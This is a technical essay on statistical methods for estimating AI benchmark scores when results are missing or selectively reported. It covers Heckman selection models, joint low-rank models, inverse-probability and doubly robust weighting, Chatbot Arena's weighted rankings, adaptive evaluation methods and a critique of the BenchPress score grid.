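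The alternative to the two-step method is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. With e = (score − f)/σ, the log-likelihood is

sum over missing scores of log Φ(−a) + sum over reported scores of [log density of the score + log Φ((a + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²))]

The last Φ in this formula is the probability that a score is reported given its value, as Schnabel and colleagues' proof requires. If ρ = 0.9 and a score has a 20% chance of being reported on average, the chance rises to 55% for a score one standard deviation above expectation and falls to about 1 in 31,000 for a score one standard deviation below it. Positivity technically holds, but the data would almost never include the scores that need the largest weights.

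### Howe's simulations

Howe tested these methods on simulated data with one recorded trait, x, ranging from −3 to 3. The outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of observing an outcome fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x, and also depended on an instrument. Each method trained ensembles of five neural networks on a pool of 2,000 units, about half of which had observed outcomes.

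The table shows how often outcomes fell inside their 90% intervals when ρ was 0.9. The figures are averages over eight runs and cover only the region where the chance of observation was 30% or less.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Bias of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Weighted by exact probabilities given x and the instrument | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman two-step | 88.9% | 0.002 |

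Weighting did worse than no weighting for the same reason as in the page-limit example. When ρ was zero, the unweighted intervals were well calibrated, so sparse data alone did not cause the failure. Disagreement among the five networks did not reveal the bias, because they all learned the same biased average. The correction worked because it modeled the correlation between the two equations. A network with the same structure but with ρ fixed at zero reached only 69.3% coverage.

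Without the instrument, the two-step method's coverage fell to 40.3% and its bias rose to 0.778. The maximum-likelihood version's coverage was nearly right, at 84.7%, but mostly because its intervals were wide. Its predictions were off by 0.582, more than the standard deviation of the noise. The estimated correlation was 0.14, while the true value was 0.9.

The simulated noise was normal, as Heckman's model assumes, so the 88.9% result shows what the method can do under favorable conditions. Howe also used real data on California house prices and wine quality, hiding half of the outcomes by a known rule that included an instrument. The table gives the calibration error (the mismatch between stated and actual coverage) in the regions where outcomes were least likely to be observed, with ρ = 0.8.

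| Method | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.201 | 0.223 |
| Weighted by exact probabilities | 0.235 | 0.252 |
| Heckman two-step | 0.051 | 0.138 |

The correction still helped on real outcomes, though no method reached 90% coverage. But Howe had built the instrument into the selection rule, so these tests don't show whether published benchmark scores have a valid instrument.

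### Heckman's model on published benchmark results

Howe also fitted the model to results from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores from research papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, such as machine translation, Howe made a grid of the eight most-reported datasets and put their scores on a common scale. Both equations used the same variables, an estimate of each method's ability from its other scores and an indicator for each dataset, so there was no instrument for reporting.

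In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimated ρ was exactly 1 or −1, probably because the data contain too little information to estimate it. This is a known problem when there is no instrument. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that the unrecorded influences on a score completely determine the unrecorded influences on its reporting.

The other fits differed in the direction of the bias. Howe estimated ρ at 0.87 for the reporting of ImageNet-ReaL scores among methods with ImageNet scores. ImageNet-ReaL is a relabeled version of the ImageNet image-recognition test. That estimate would mean researchers tend to report better-than-expected results. For machine translation, the estimate was −0.90, which would mean the opposite. Howe treats these fits as a warning about method, and they are weak evidence about how researchers choose what to report.

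Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible reporting instruments, but both have problems. Conferences with strict page limits may attract better or worse papers, which would make the limit related to the scores. Release dates affect which datasets a paper could have used, but newer methods also tend to score higher, so the analyst would have to account for ability very well. A conference could create a more credible instrument by giving randomly chosen authors extra pages for results.

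### Joint models of scores and reporting

Heckman's maximum-likelihood method is a joint model, which describes the scores and the mask together. Other joint models use the grid's low-rank structure instead of an instrument.

Suppose the 100 strong models from the earlier example all have a score on a second benchmark too. Of the models that score 70 on the first benchmark, half score 50 on the second and half score 70. Of those that score 90 on the first, half score 70 on the second and half score 90. Developers still decide whether to report the first score based only on that score.

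| Second score | Models | Reported 70s | Reported 90s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 15 | 25 |
| 90 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Predicting the first score from the second reduces the bias but does not remove it. Among reported models with a second score of 70, the first score averages 82.5. Applying the average for each second score to all 100 models gives a mean of 81.25, which is closer to the true mean of 80 than the plain mean of 82.5.

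Predicting the second score from the first works. Reported models with a first score of 70 average 60 on the second benchmark, and those with a first score of 90 average 80. Selection doesn't distort these averages, because it depends only on the first score. So the second score is on average 10 points below the first. All 100 models average 70 on the second benchmark, so they must average 80 on the first.

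The table also gives the reporting probabilities. All 25 models with a second score of 50 have a first score of 70, and 15 of those first scores are reported, so the chance of reporting a 70 is 0.6. Similarly, the chance of reporting a 90 is 1. The middle row is consistent with both values, since 15/0.6 + 25/1 = 50.

Sportisse, Boyer and Josse (2019), in *Estimation and imputation in Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, extend this reverse regression to low-rank grids. They call columns like the second benchmark "pivot columns", and their method needs as many of them as there are hidden numbers per row. Given the other columns, a pivot score must have no effect on whether the score of interest is missing. The method does not need a formula for the reporting rule.

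They also prove that the data identify the model's parameters under a stricter set of assumptions:

- the hidden numbers and the noise are normally distributed, and the analyst knows the rank and the noise level
- in each selectively reported column, the chance of a report depends only on the score itself, and always rises or always falls with it
- the remaining columns are complete or missing completely at random (MCAR)
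- given the scores, gaps in one column are independent of gaps in another

Sportisse and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids of 1,000 rows and 10 columns, with two hidden numbers per row. Seven columns had selective gaps, and 35% of all entries were missing. Of the methods compared, only theirs gave unbiased estimates of the mean, variance and covariances they examined, and it had the lowest error on missing entries. However, the method was given the true rank and noise level, which an analyst would normally have to estimate. The researchers also took medical records of 3,159 trauma patients and hid about half of the heart-rate measurements by a rule based on heart rate. Their method had the lowest error there too.

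Benchmark grids may not meet these assumptions. Developers often report suites of tests together, so gaps in different columns are unlikely to be independent. The best candidates for pivot columns are tests that an outside evaluator runs on every model. Even these would fail if developers looked at the outside result when deciding whether to publish their own.

Statisticians call a variable with this role a shadow variable. It is related to the score but has no effect on reporting once the score is known, whereas a reporting instrument affects reporting but not the score. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proposes using measurements made by AI as a weaker form of shadow variable.

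### Simple and flexible reporting rules

Joint models can also assume that many rows and columns share one reporting rule. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) combines a model that sorts users into clusters with a rule called CPT-v, which has one reporting probability for each star rating. The clusters serve a similar purpose to the second benchmark above. If the clusters have different mixes of ratings but share the same five probabilities, differences in how many ratings they are missing provide evidence about those probabilities.

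The models were trained on the Yahoo song ratings that users had chosen to give. On randomly assigned songs, CPT-v and a version that also allowed for each song's popularity predicted ratings better than both the same cluster model without a reporting rule and an unweighted low-rank fit. On songs that users had chosen to rate, the cluster model without a reporting rule did best.

Hernández-Lobato, Houlsby and Ghahramani (2014) used more flexible models in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data*. They fitted one low-rank model to the ratings and another to the mask, and let the effect of a rating on its chance of appearing vary by user and by song. The table gives the average log-probability each model assigned to the true Yahoo ratings, so values closer to zero are better.

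| Model | Songs users chose to rate | Random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank with flexible reporting rule | −1.172 | −1.578 |
| Low-rank, assuming MAR | −1.204 | −1.566 |
| Clusters with CPT-v | −1.399 | −1.277 |
| Clusters, assuming MAR | −1.278 | −1.558 |
| Overall rating frequencies in the test set | −1.551 | −1.227 |

On random songs, the flexible joint model did slightly worse than the version that ignored selection, and barely better than giving each of the five ratings a 20% chance, which scores −1.609. CPT-v did much better with only five reporting probabilities, but it did not beat the baseline in the last row, which makes the same prediction for every cell using rating frequencies that an analyst would not normally know. The models' ranking on user-chosen songs poorly predicted their ranking on random songs.

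Assuming a simple selection rule can also make predictions worse if the rule is wrong. Hernández-Lobato and colleagues simulated horror and romance fans. Half of them mostly rated films they liked, and the other half mostly rated films they disliked. CPT-v, which assumes that everyone follows the same rule, scored worse on the missing ratings (−2.335) than the cluster model that ignored selection (−1.531).

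Schnabel and colleagues compared their weighted low-rank fit with these joint models. On random Yahoo songs, the weighted fit had a squared error of 0.989, compared with 1.115 for CPT-v and 2.175 for the flexible joint model, but it had the advantage of a random sample for estimating its probabilities. It had no such sample on the coat-shopping data, and its error was still lower than the flexible model's, at 1.093 compared with 1.214.

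The more recent joint model by Chen and colleagues improved predictions of MovieLens film ratings, but again only for ratings that users had chosen to give. It links the scores and the mask through shared hidden numbers, so it can represent a developer that avoids tests its AI model is generally bad at. It isn't designed for a developer that withholds a result because a particular run went badly.

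If all models' scores are reported under the same rule, it may be possible to rank the models even if their true scores can't be recovered. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) models the chance of observing a cell as a constant for that cell multiplied by an unknown function of its score, with the same function for all cells. For example, if wrong answers are half as likely to appear as right ones, the apparent odds of a right answer double for every model, so the ranking does not change. The ranking stayed the same for this reason when Qu and colleagues deleted every model's wrong answers from the same columns. It can change if only some developers withhold wrong answers.

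## Evaluations in which the sampling probabilities are known

Selective reporting stops being a problem if an evaluator randomly chooses which cells to run and records the probabilities. Whether a cell holds a score then depends on the random draw rather than the value of the score, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the mask or a reporting instrument. Some AI evaluations come close to this. Voting websites choose which AI models to show each voter, and an evaluator with a limited budget can run each AI model on a random subset of a benchmark's items.

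### The weighted likelihood of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a question, receive answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turned about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models into a ranking. The site chooses the pair for each vote, and it chose closely matched pairs more often because ranking them takes more votes.

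The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength ξ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the logistic curve applied to a difference in strength. The table of differences has rank at most two, because each entry is the dot product of a row pair (ξ, 1) and a column pair (1, −ξ), where ξ is the strength of the model in that row or column. With 50 AI models, 49 free numbers determine the odds for all 1,225 pairs.

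Let P be the probability that the site picked a given pair, p the modeled probability that the first of the two wins, and h the vote, which is 1 if the first wins and 0 otherwise. Chiang and colleagues choose the strengths that maximize

sum over votes of (1/P) × [h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p)]

This is the weighted log-likelihood used for right and wrong answers, applied to votes. The weighted fit estimates the result for a population of votes in which every pair is equally common.

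As with other low-rank fits, the weights matter most when the fitted model is wrong, which here means that a single strength for each AI model can't describe the results. Suppose three AI models have the following win rates, and the site shows one pair much more often than the others.

| Pair | Result | Share of votes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 60% | 80% | 1.25 |
| B and C | B wins 70% | 10% | 10 |
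| C and A | C wins 55% | 10% | 10 |

With many votes, the unweighted fit ranks A first and gives it a 58% chance of beating B. The weighted fit ranks B first and gives it a 52% chance of beating A, because if each model faced its two opponents equally often, B would win 55% of its votes and A only 52.5%. A still wins most of its votes against B, so the weighted ranking is correct only for the target that Chiang and colleagues chose.

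They also estimate each pair's win rate without the Bradley–Terry model, using the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimator works even if the sampling probabilities change over time, so the site can adapt them. Their rule picks each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote on it would narrow the confidence interval. In simulated voting, it needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 for uniform picking. For the Bradley–Terry strengths, it needed 16,400 votes, compared with 17,200.

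The weights correct for which pairs the site shows, but not for who votes or what they ask. Chiang and colleagues expect most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may not resemble those of other users.

### Arena's practice in 2026

The site, now called Arena, still reweights its votes. Its earlier rules, in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, gave a new AI model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, the top ten a weight of 3, and most others a weight of 1. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, though some new and leading ones have higher chances.

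Arena changed its weights in July 2025. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, each battle now counts in inverse proportion to how often battles like it appear. As a result, the confidence intervals widened and more AI models tied. Outside researchers also follow the 2024 method. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) weights win counts by inverse probability so that commonly shown pairs don't dominate its rankings.

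Arena's claim that reweighting keeps its scores unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities is too strong, because some pairs of AI models have no chance of being sampled. Arena never pairs two unreleased AI models, which developers can test privately, and it can't pair a retired AI model with one that arrives later. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how those pairs would compare from their results against common opponents, which works only as far as a single strength per AI model is enough to predict the results. Users also decide whether to vote, and nobody knows the probability that they will.

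Known probabilities don't protect against biased votes either. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles partway through, and since May it has counted those votes. Arena found that these voters favored the answer on the left and that models from the same organization as the model used earlier in the chat had an advantage. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. Weights couldn't have corrected these biases, because they affect how people vote and not which pairs they see.

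A single strength per AI model also can't represent one model being better at coding and another at translation. Giving each AI model a separate strength for every topic and language produces a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions, which a low-rank model can estimate from the same votes. The site's probabilities cover only part of the selection, because the site picks the pair but the user picks the topic. The information that one vote gives about a difference in strength is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one side wins. This is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.09 when one side wins 90% of the time. Confidence intervals have to allow for this unevenness and for any bias from the low-rank fit.

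### The doubly robust estimator

When an evaluator runs only some of a benchmark's items, a low-rank fit can predict the rest, but its predictions may be biased. Inverse-probability weighting is unbiased but noisy. The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), combines them. For one AI model, N items and a prediction ŝ for every item,

estimate = (1/N) × sum over all items of ŝ + (1/N) × sum over observed items of (score − ŝ) / π

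If the predictions are held fixed and the mask is redrawn many times, the second part averages to (1/N) × the sum over all items of (score − ŝ), as with the weighted loss. Adding the first part cancels the predictions and leaves the true mean, so the estimator is unbiased. This requires every π to be correct and above zero, but the predictions can be arbitrarily bad. According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a poor predictor may lose much of the efficiency gain but adds no bias.

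Suppose an evaluator runs an AI model on 100 random items from a benchmark of 1,000, so each item's sampling probability π is 0.1. The predicted scores average 0.70 over all 1,000 items, and the actual scores on the 100 sampled items average 0.04 lower than predicted. The residuals add up to −4, and weighting each one by 1/π = 10 gives −40. Dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of −0.04, so the estimated mean score on the full benchmark is 0.66.

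The same calculation can start from the observed scores. If they average 0.64, the predictions for those 100 items must average 0.68, which is below the overall 0.70. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly harder items than the benchmark as a whole, so the estimator raises 0.64 by 0.02. Statisticians call predictions used in this way a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average that helps to remove chance variation from an estimate. A more general version multiplies the adjustment by a constant λ:

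estimate = mean observed score − λ × (mean prediction on observed items − mean prediction on all items)

The best λ is the covariance of scores and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. It reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of the plain mean, where ρ is the correlation between scores and predictions. If the items are right-or-wrong questions and the true accuracy is 66%, the plain mean of 100 items has a standard error of 4.5 points. A correlation of 0.6 reduces this to 3.6 points, the same as the plain mean of 148 items. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it to 4.3 points.

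The name "doubly robust" refers to what happens when the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. With estimates π̂ in place of π,

bias = (1/N) × sum over all items of (score − ŝ) × (π/π̂ − 1)

This is the earlier bias formula with the residual in place of the loss. The bias is zero if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In the example of 100 strong and 100 weak AI models, using a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the weak models lowered the Horvitz–Thompson mean from 60 to 50. With the same wrong probability, and predictions that are exact for the strong models and 4 points too low for the weak ones, the doubly robust estimate would average 59. But if developers withhold results because the scores are low, both the predictions and the estimated probabilities are likely to be wrong.

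### A low-rank fit as a control variate

*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) uses this estimator with predictions from low-rank matrix completion. The columns of its grid are prompts, and the rows are anchor models and target models. Anchor models have scores from past evaluations on many prompts, and target models have scores on a small random fraction of them.

If the same scores are used to make the predictions and to correct them, a flexible fit can match those scores almost perfectly, making the residuals close to zero even if the predictions for other prompts are badly off. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the target models' observed prompts into groups. They hide one group at a time from the completion algorithm, predict its scores from the remaining data and compute the residuals from those predictions.

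CollabEval was tested on five datasets covering instruction following, multiple-choice questions, question answering with sources, translation and software repair. Its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. When the observed fraction was small, its intervals for individual AI models were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the plain mean, which would need about 56% more scores to match them. CollabEval needed about 45% of the scores to reach the precision that the plain mean reached with 60%. The improvement was largest with roughly 10% to 20% of the scores observed, and shrank as more were observed.

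Treating the filled-in scores as real produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely and estimates that were sometimes less accurate than the plain mean. A low-rank fit can thus help reduce noise even when it isn't accurate enough to replace the missing scores.

Running two target models on the same random prompts worked best for comparing them, because a hard prompt then lowers both scores. Intervals for the difference between their scores were over 30% narrower than with separate random prompts and no predictions. The choice of anchor models affected the size of the improvement but not the coverage, and the improvement was smallest with only the lowest-scoring anchors.

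The guarantee applies to large samples and requires that the choice of prompts be unrelated to the prompts themselves. An evaluator can ensure this by choosing the prompts at random. If a developer picked the prompts for its own reasons, the method can't make them representative.

### AI models better than those seen before

Evaluators most need predictions for new AI models, which are often better than any in the existing grid. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways to estimate a benchmark score from at most 50 items. It used 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 AI models, and treated some of the AI models as already evaluated and the rest as new.

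When the new AI models were chosen at random, most methods were more accurate than the plain mean of 50 random items. The best method reduced the average error by 42%. A much simpler one, which fits a regression to predict the full score from random items, reduced it by 37%, compared with 30% for a leading method based on item response theory. Learning from other AI models' results mattered more than how the methods selected items.

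When the new AI models were the best performers, most methods did no better than the plain mean. The exception was an AIPW estimator that Zhang and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It fits a separate regression for each new AI model, predicting its score on an item from the older models' scores on that item. When the sampling probabilities are equal, its formula is the one that gave 0.66 in the example. It beat the plain mean in both settings, but the gains were modest and shrank as the new AI models outperformed the older ones by more.

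Their version trains the regression on the same 50 items it uses for the correction, so it isn't exactly unbiased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the sample grows. Fisch and colleagues address this problem by holding out groups.

A later comparison suggests that the advantage may be small. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), each method used 10% of the items on seven datasets to predict scores for AI models unlike those in its training data. The plain mean of random items beat every method except AIPW, and its confidence intervals overlapped AIPW's on all four measures of accuracy.

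With very few items, a biased prediction can still be more accurate than an unbiased estimate. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) predict an AI model's score from how similar its answers are to other models' answers. The table gives mean absolute errors on two collections of benchmarks, one with 93 AI models and one with 45.

| Method | First, 1 item | First, 8 items | Second, 1 item | Second, 8 items |
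|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Prediction from similar answers | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

On the first collection, the plain mean did better than the prediction once there were eight items. The ensemble did best throughout, but it lacks the doubly robust estimator's protection against bias.

### Choosing cells as the results come in

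Evaluators can save more by using earlier results to choose which cells to run next, but they must then record the sampling probability at every step. Suppose a benchmark has only two items, and an AI model gets one right and one wrong, so its true score is 0.5. The evaluator runs one item at random. If the answer is right, the evaluator always runs the other item. If it is wrong, the evaluator runs the other item only a quarter of the time. Overall, the evaluator runs both items 62.5% of the time. The table gives the average estimate in each case.

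| First answer | Plain mean | Second item weighted by its probability at that step | Second item weighted by 1/0.625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Only weights based on the recorded probabilities give the right average. Using the overall frequency gives the wrong average because the second item is more likely to run when its answer is wrong. Even with the correct weights, the estimate is noisy. One time in eight it is 2, although the scale ends at 1.

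The predictions may change during the evaluation too, as long as each one uses only earlier results. Under that condition, *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) shows that the doubly robust estimator is unbiased and, in large experiments, close to normally distributed. Someone who has only the finished grid can't reconstruct the sampling probabilities, because the mask doesn't record the order of the runs or the probabilities used at each step.

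Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this approach to estimate one AI model's accuracy. They learn the questions' hidden numbers from older AI models' answers and update the new model's hidden numbers after each answer. At each step they draw a question with probability q and compute

step estimate = mean prediction over all questions + (1/N) × (score − ŝ) / q

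The final estimate is the average over all steps. The sampling rule favors questions whose answers are hard to predict and those that reveal the most about the new model's hidden numbers. In theory, if each question's chance p of a right answer were known, the best sampling probability q would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A question with p = 0.5 would then be 1.7 times as likely to be sampled as one with p = 0.9.

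Wu and colleagues also set a floor on every question's sampling probability, by default 5% of its probability under uniform sampling. This limits each residual's weight to 20 times what it would be under uniform sampling. Unlike clipping, the floor adds no bias, because it is part of the sampling plan.

The method was tested on 2,200 AI models, using complete results from 2,200 earlier ones to learn the questions' hidden numbers. On a benchmark of 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptively chosen questions gave intervals as narrow as those from about 7,500 chosen uniformly. The 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both older and newer models. The method saved fewer questions as the historical grid became emptier, and it had only a small advantage over simpler methods when 0.1% of the cells were filled. When the benchmark had no earlier results and the hidden numbers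 were transferred from another benchmark, the largest gain was 32%.

The large savings don't contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues had thousands of earlier AI models to learn from and chose the questions adaptively, and their new models were later releases of all abilities, not only the best performers. Their coverage guarantee applies only to large samples and assumes that the same question can be drawn more than once. They warn that simply forbidding repeats can make the intervals unreliable.

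### Searching for the best AI model

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces PULSE, a method that aims to find the best AI model on a benchmark with as few runs as possible. At each step, PULSE picks the AI model with the highest plausible score, measured by the upper end of its current confidence interval. It then runs that AI model on a random batch of items it hasn't yet been run on.

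With one item per step, the estimate after each run is

(1/N) × [scores already observed + λ × predictions for the unseen items + (new score − λ × its prediction) / π]

Here π is one over the number of unseen items. Suppose an AI model has answered 66 of its first 100 items correctly, 900 items remain, every prediction is 0.70 and λ = 1. A right answer on the next item gives an estimate of (66 + 630 + 270) / 1,000 = 0.966, and a wrong one gives (66 + 630 − 630) / 1,000 = 0.066. If the AI model would get 66% of the remaining items right, the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.66. A single step is unbiased but almost useless alone, so the method averages over steps and, in the experiments, runs 64 items at a time.

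For this step estimate to be unbiased, the evaluator needs to choose the items within each row at random and fix the prediction, λ and π before the new score arrives. The choice of AI model doesn't have to be random, because each row has its own target average.

Tolochinsky and colleagues used Wu and colleagues' data, with older AI models for training and newer ones as the candidates in the search. They varied the gap between the top two candidates from one to three percentage points and repeated each search 500 times. To find the best AI model 95% of the time, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than the same search without predictions. A version that treated predictions as real scores did worst at every number of runs allowed, because errors in the predictions can favor one AI model over another.

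The average of the step estimates can be biased even though each estimate is unbiased. An AI model that does badly at first by chance gets fewer further runs, so later results do less to offset its early bad luck, as with the plain mean in the two-item example. The theorem of Tolochinsky and colleagues limits the probability that the average is far from the true score, which is enough for choosing a winner. An evaluator who also wants to publish an unbiased score for each AI model should use a separate random sample whose size doesn't depend on the results.

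## Public benchmark grids and the cells nobody ran

Public benchmark grids have no sampling plan. Developers and outside evaluators run the tests that suit them, and someone else gathers the published results into a table. Nobody knows the probability that a given cell would be filled, and for some cells it is zero. How much weighting could help depends on why the cells are empty.

### Why cells are empty

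Running tests is expensive. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 running nine AI models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 per cell. A single run of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, can cost from $7.80 to $2,829. A PaperBench run, in which agents replicate research papers, costs about $9,500. At $500 per cell, filling the 8,568 empty cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid would cost more than $4 million, although many of its benchmarks cost less to run than agent tests.

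Release dates also leave gaps. The grid includes both the AIME 2026 mathematics contest and a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and hardly anyone has a reason to run that contest on such an old model. The grid behind *Coresets Before Score Sets* lacks some entries because outsiders can't run a model once its provider retires it.

Other cells can't hold a score, or only one company could fill them. Twelve of the 133 benchmarks test vision or a mix of text and images, which rules out text-only models. The dataset's web page, *benchpress score matrix*, also lists internal tests at OpenAI and Microsoft. Most are not among the 133, but OpenAI's internal instruction-following test is. Other developers can't run it, so the cells for their models stay empty unless OpenAI tests them.

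Finally, people tend to run well-known benchmarks on well-known models.

| Why the cell is empty | Traits that might account for it | Could weighting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Price of the AI model, length of the test | Yes, if someone ran similar cells |
| Benchmark newer than the AI model | Release dates | Only if people sometimes test older AI models |
| AI model retired before the benchmark came out | Retirement date | No |
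| AI model can't take the input | Input types | No, and the cell doesn't belong in the target average |
| Benchmark private to one developer | Developer | Not for other developers' models, unless the owner tests them |
| Little public attention | Provider, release date, benchmark type | Partly |

Scores missing because of cost, release dates or attention could be missing at random (MAR) given release date, provider and benchmark type. This assumption is most doubtful for attention, because AI models attract attention partly by scoring well. The data can still be MAR if the grid includes the scores that attracted the attention. An unweighted low-rank fit can still work if attention follows general ability instead, or if a laboratory skips models that its staff consider weak.

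Some cells can't be run because the model has been retired or the benchmark is private. These cells violate positivity, the assumption in inverse-probability weighting that every cell has some chance of being observed. Only a low-rank fit could fill them, and only if the model's row and the benchmark's column overlap enough with the rest of the grid.

### How Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their grid

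Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with a few prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected every score in their official documents. Those documents usually compare the new model with competitors, so the researchers added each competitor to the list and repeated the search until no new names appeared. They then filled some of the gaps from leaderboards. This procedure favors well-known models, because a model that nobody uses as a comparison is unlikely to make the list.

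In May 2026 the raw grid had 188 AI models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%). Merging near-duplicates left 181 models, 304 benchmarks and 4,177 scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then removed models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight, and repeated this until every remaining model and benchmark met its minimum. This produced the grid of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores (23.3% of cells).

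The filter kept 62% of the 4,177 scores but fewer than half of the models and benchmarks. It also changed the target average, which now covers only frequently tested models and frequently reported benchmarks. Weighting can't undo this, because the filter removed the sparsest rows and columns, whose scores would have needed the largest weights.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that roughly half of the scores in their dataset come from sources outside the model's own provider, but in a figure caption they attribute roughly four in five to the provider's own materials. As worded, these can't both be right. The caption's figure may also include scores that providers published for competitors' models. In that case, about half of the scores would be providers' figures for their own models, about 30% would be their figures for competitors' models, and about 20% would come from leaderboards and other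 third parties. Each row of the dataset gives a source type and a web address, so anyone could check this by counting. The split matters because a developer can withhold its own poor results.

### The rank-2 logit fit

Their prediction method, BenchPress, fills the grid in five steps.

1. Convert each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)), the logit. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.
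2. Standardize each column, using the mean and standard deviation of its observed values.
3. Compute a baseline for each cell, which is the row average plus the column average minus the overall average. The standardized columns all average zero, so the baseline is just the AI model's own average.
4. Give each row and each column two hidden numbers, and choose them to minimize the sum over observed cells of (value − baseline − u·v)², plus 0.1 times the sum of all squared hidden numbers. The algorithm alternates between rows and columns, and BenchPress averages the results from ten random starts.
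5. Undo the standardization and the logit to get predicted scores.

The fourth step is an unweighted fit because it counts every observed score once. But the baseline comes from plain averages, which uneven gaps can distort. Suppose four AI models would score 80, 60, 40 and 20 on each of two benchmarks, but only the best two have scores on the second. This example omits the logit for simplicity. The second column has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. The third model's only observed score, 40 on the first benchmark, is 0.45 standard deviations below that column's mean. Its baseline on the second benchmark is therefore 70 − 4.5 = 65.5, although its true score is 40 and a better model scored 60.

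The u·v term can correct such errors, but doing so uses up some of its flexibility. Even if a single ability determines every score, the correction may have to combine a level for each column, a slope for each column and an adjustment for each row's average. That can take three hidden numbers per row, but BenchPress has only two. Ho and colleagues' method avoids this problem by estimating capabilities and difficulties together.

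Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two hidden numbers based on two checks. With softImpute, the error on held-out scores was lowest at rank two. On the logit scale, this was still true when they held out the 17 newest models as a group, so the result doesn't come from copying scores between sibling models. They also examined blocks of the grid with no gaps, where two components explained more than 90% of the variation. But these blocks are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only six AI models, so five components would explain all the variation whatever the scores were.

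### How accurate the predictions are

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos randomly hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of the grid. The median absolute error was 4.6 points, compared with 10.0 points for predicting each benchmark's average on the logit scale. BenchPress correctly ordered 84% of pairs of models on the same benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. Some errors were much larger than the median, and prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of the hidden scores were about 27 points wide.

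A second test imitated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, the training data included only the scores of models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The typical error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last of these figures is too optimistic, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the grid, so with ten revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 errors on hidden scores. The published error of 0.5 points is therefore a poor guide to how well BenchPress predicted the hidden scores.

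The same convention makes another result look better, a median error of 3.9 points when each model keeps only its scores on five chosen benchmarks. If every model had all five scores, about 16% of the errors would be zero by definition. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also chose the five benchmarks using the same grid, and they caution against treating the result as an estimate for new data.

### Hidden cells come from reported cells

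All of these tests hide published scores, because a prediction can only be checked against a known score. The 4.6-point error was therefore measured only on reported cells, not on the 8,568 empty cells that the method is meant to predict.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented, which violates the uniform-sampling assumption behind standard guarantees for matrix completion. They accept this because they want only a rough idea of each score, and because stricter requirements would leave too few scores to work with.

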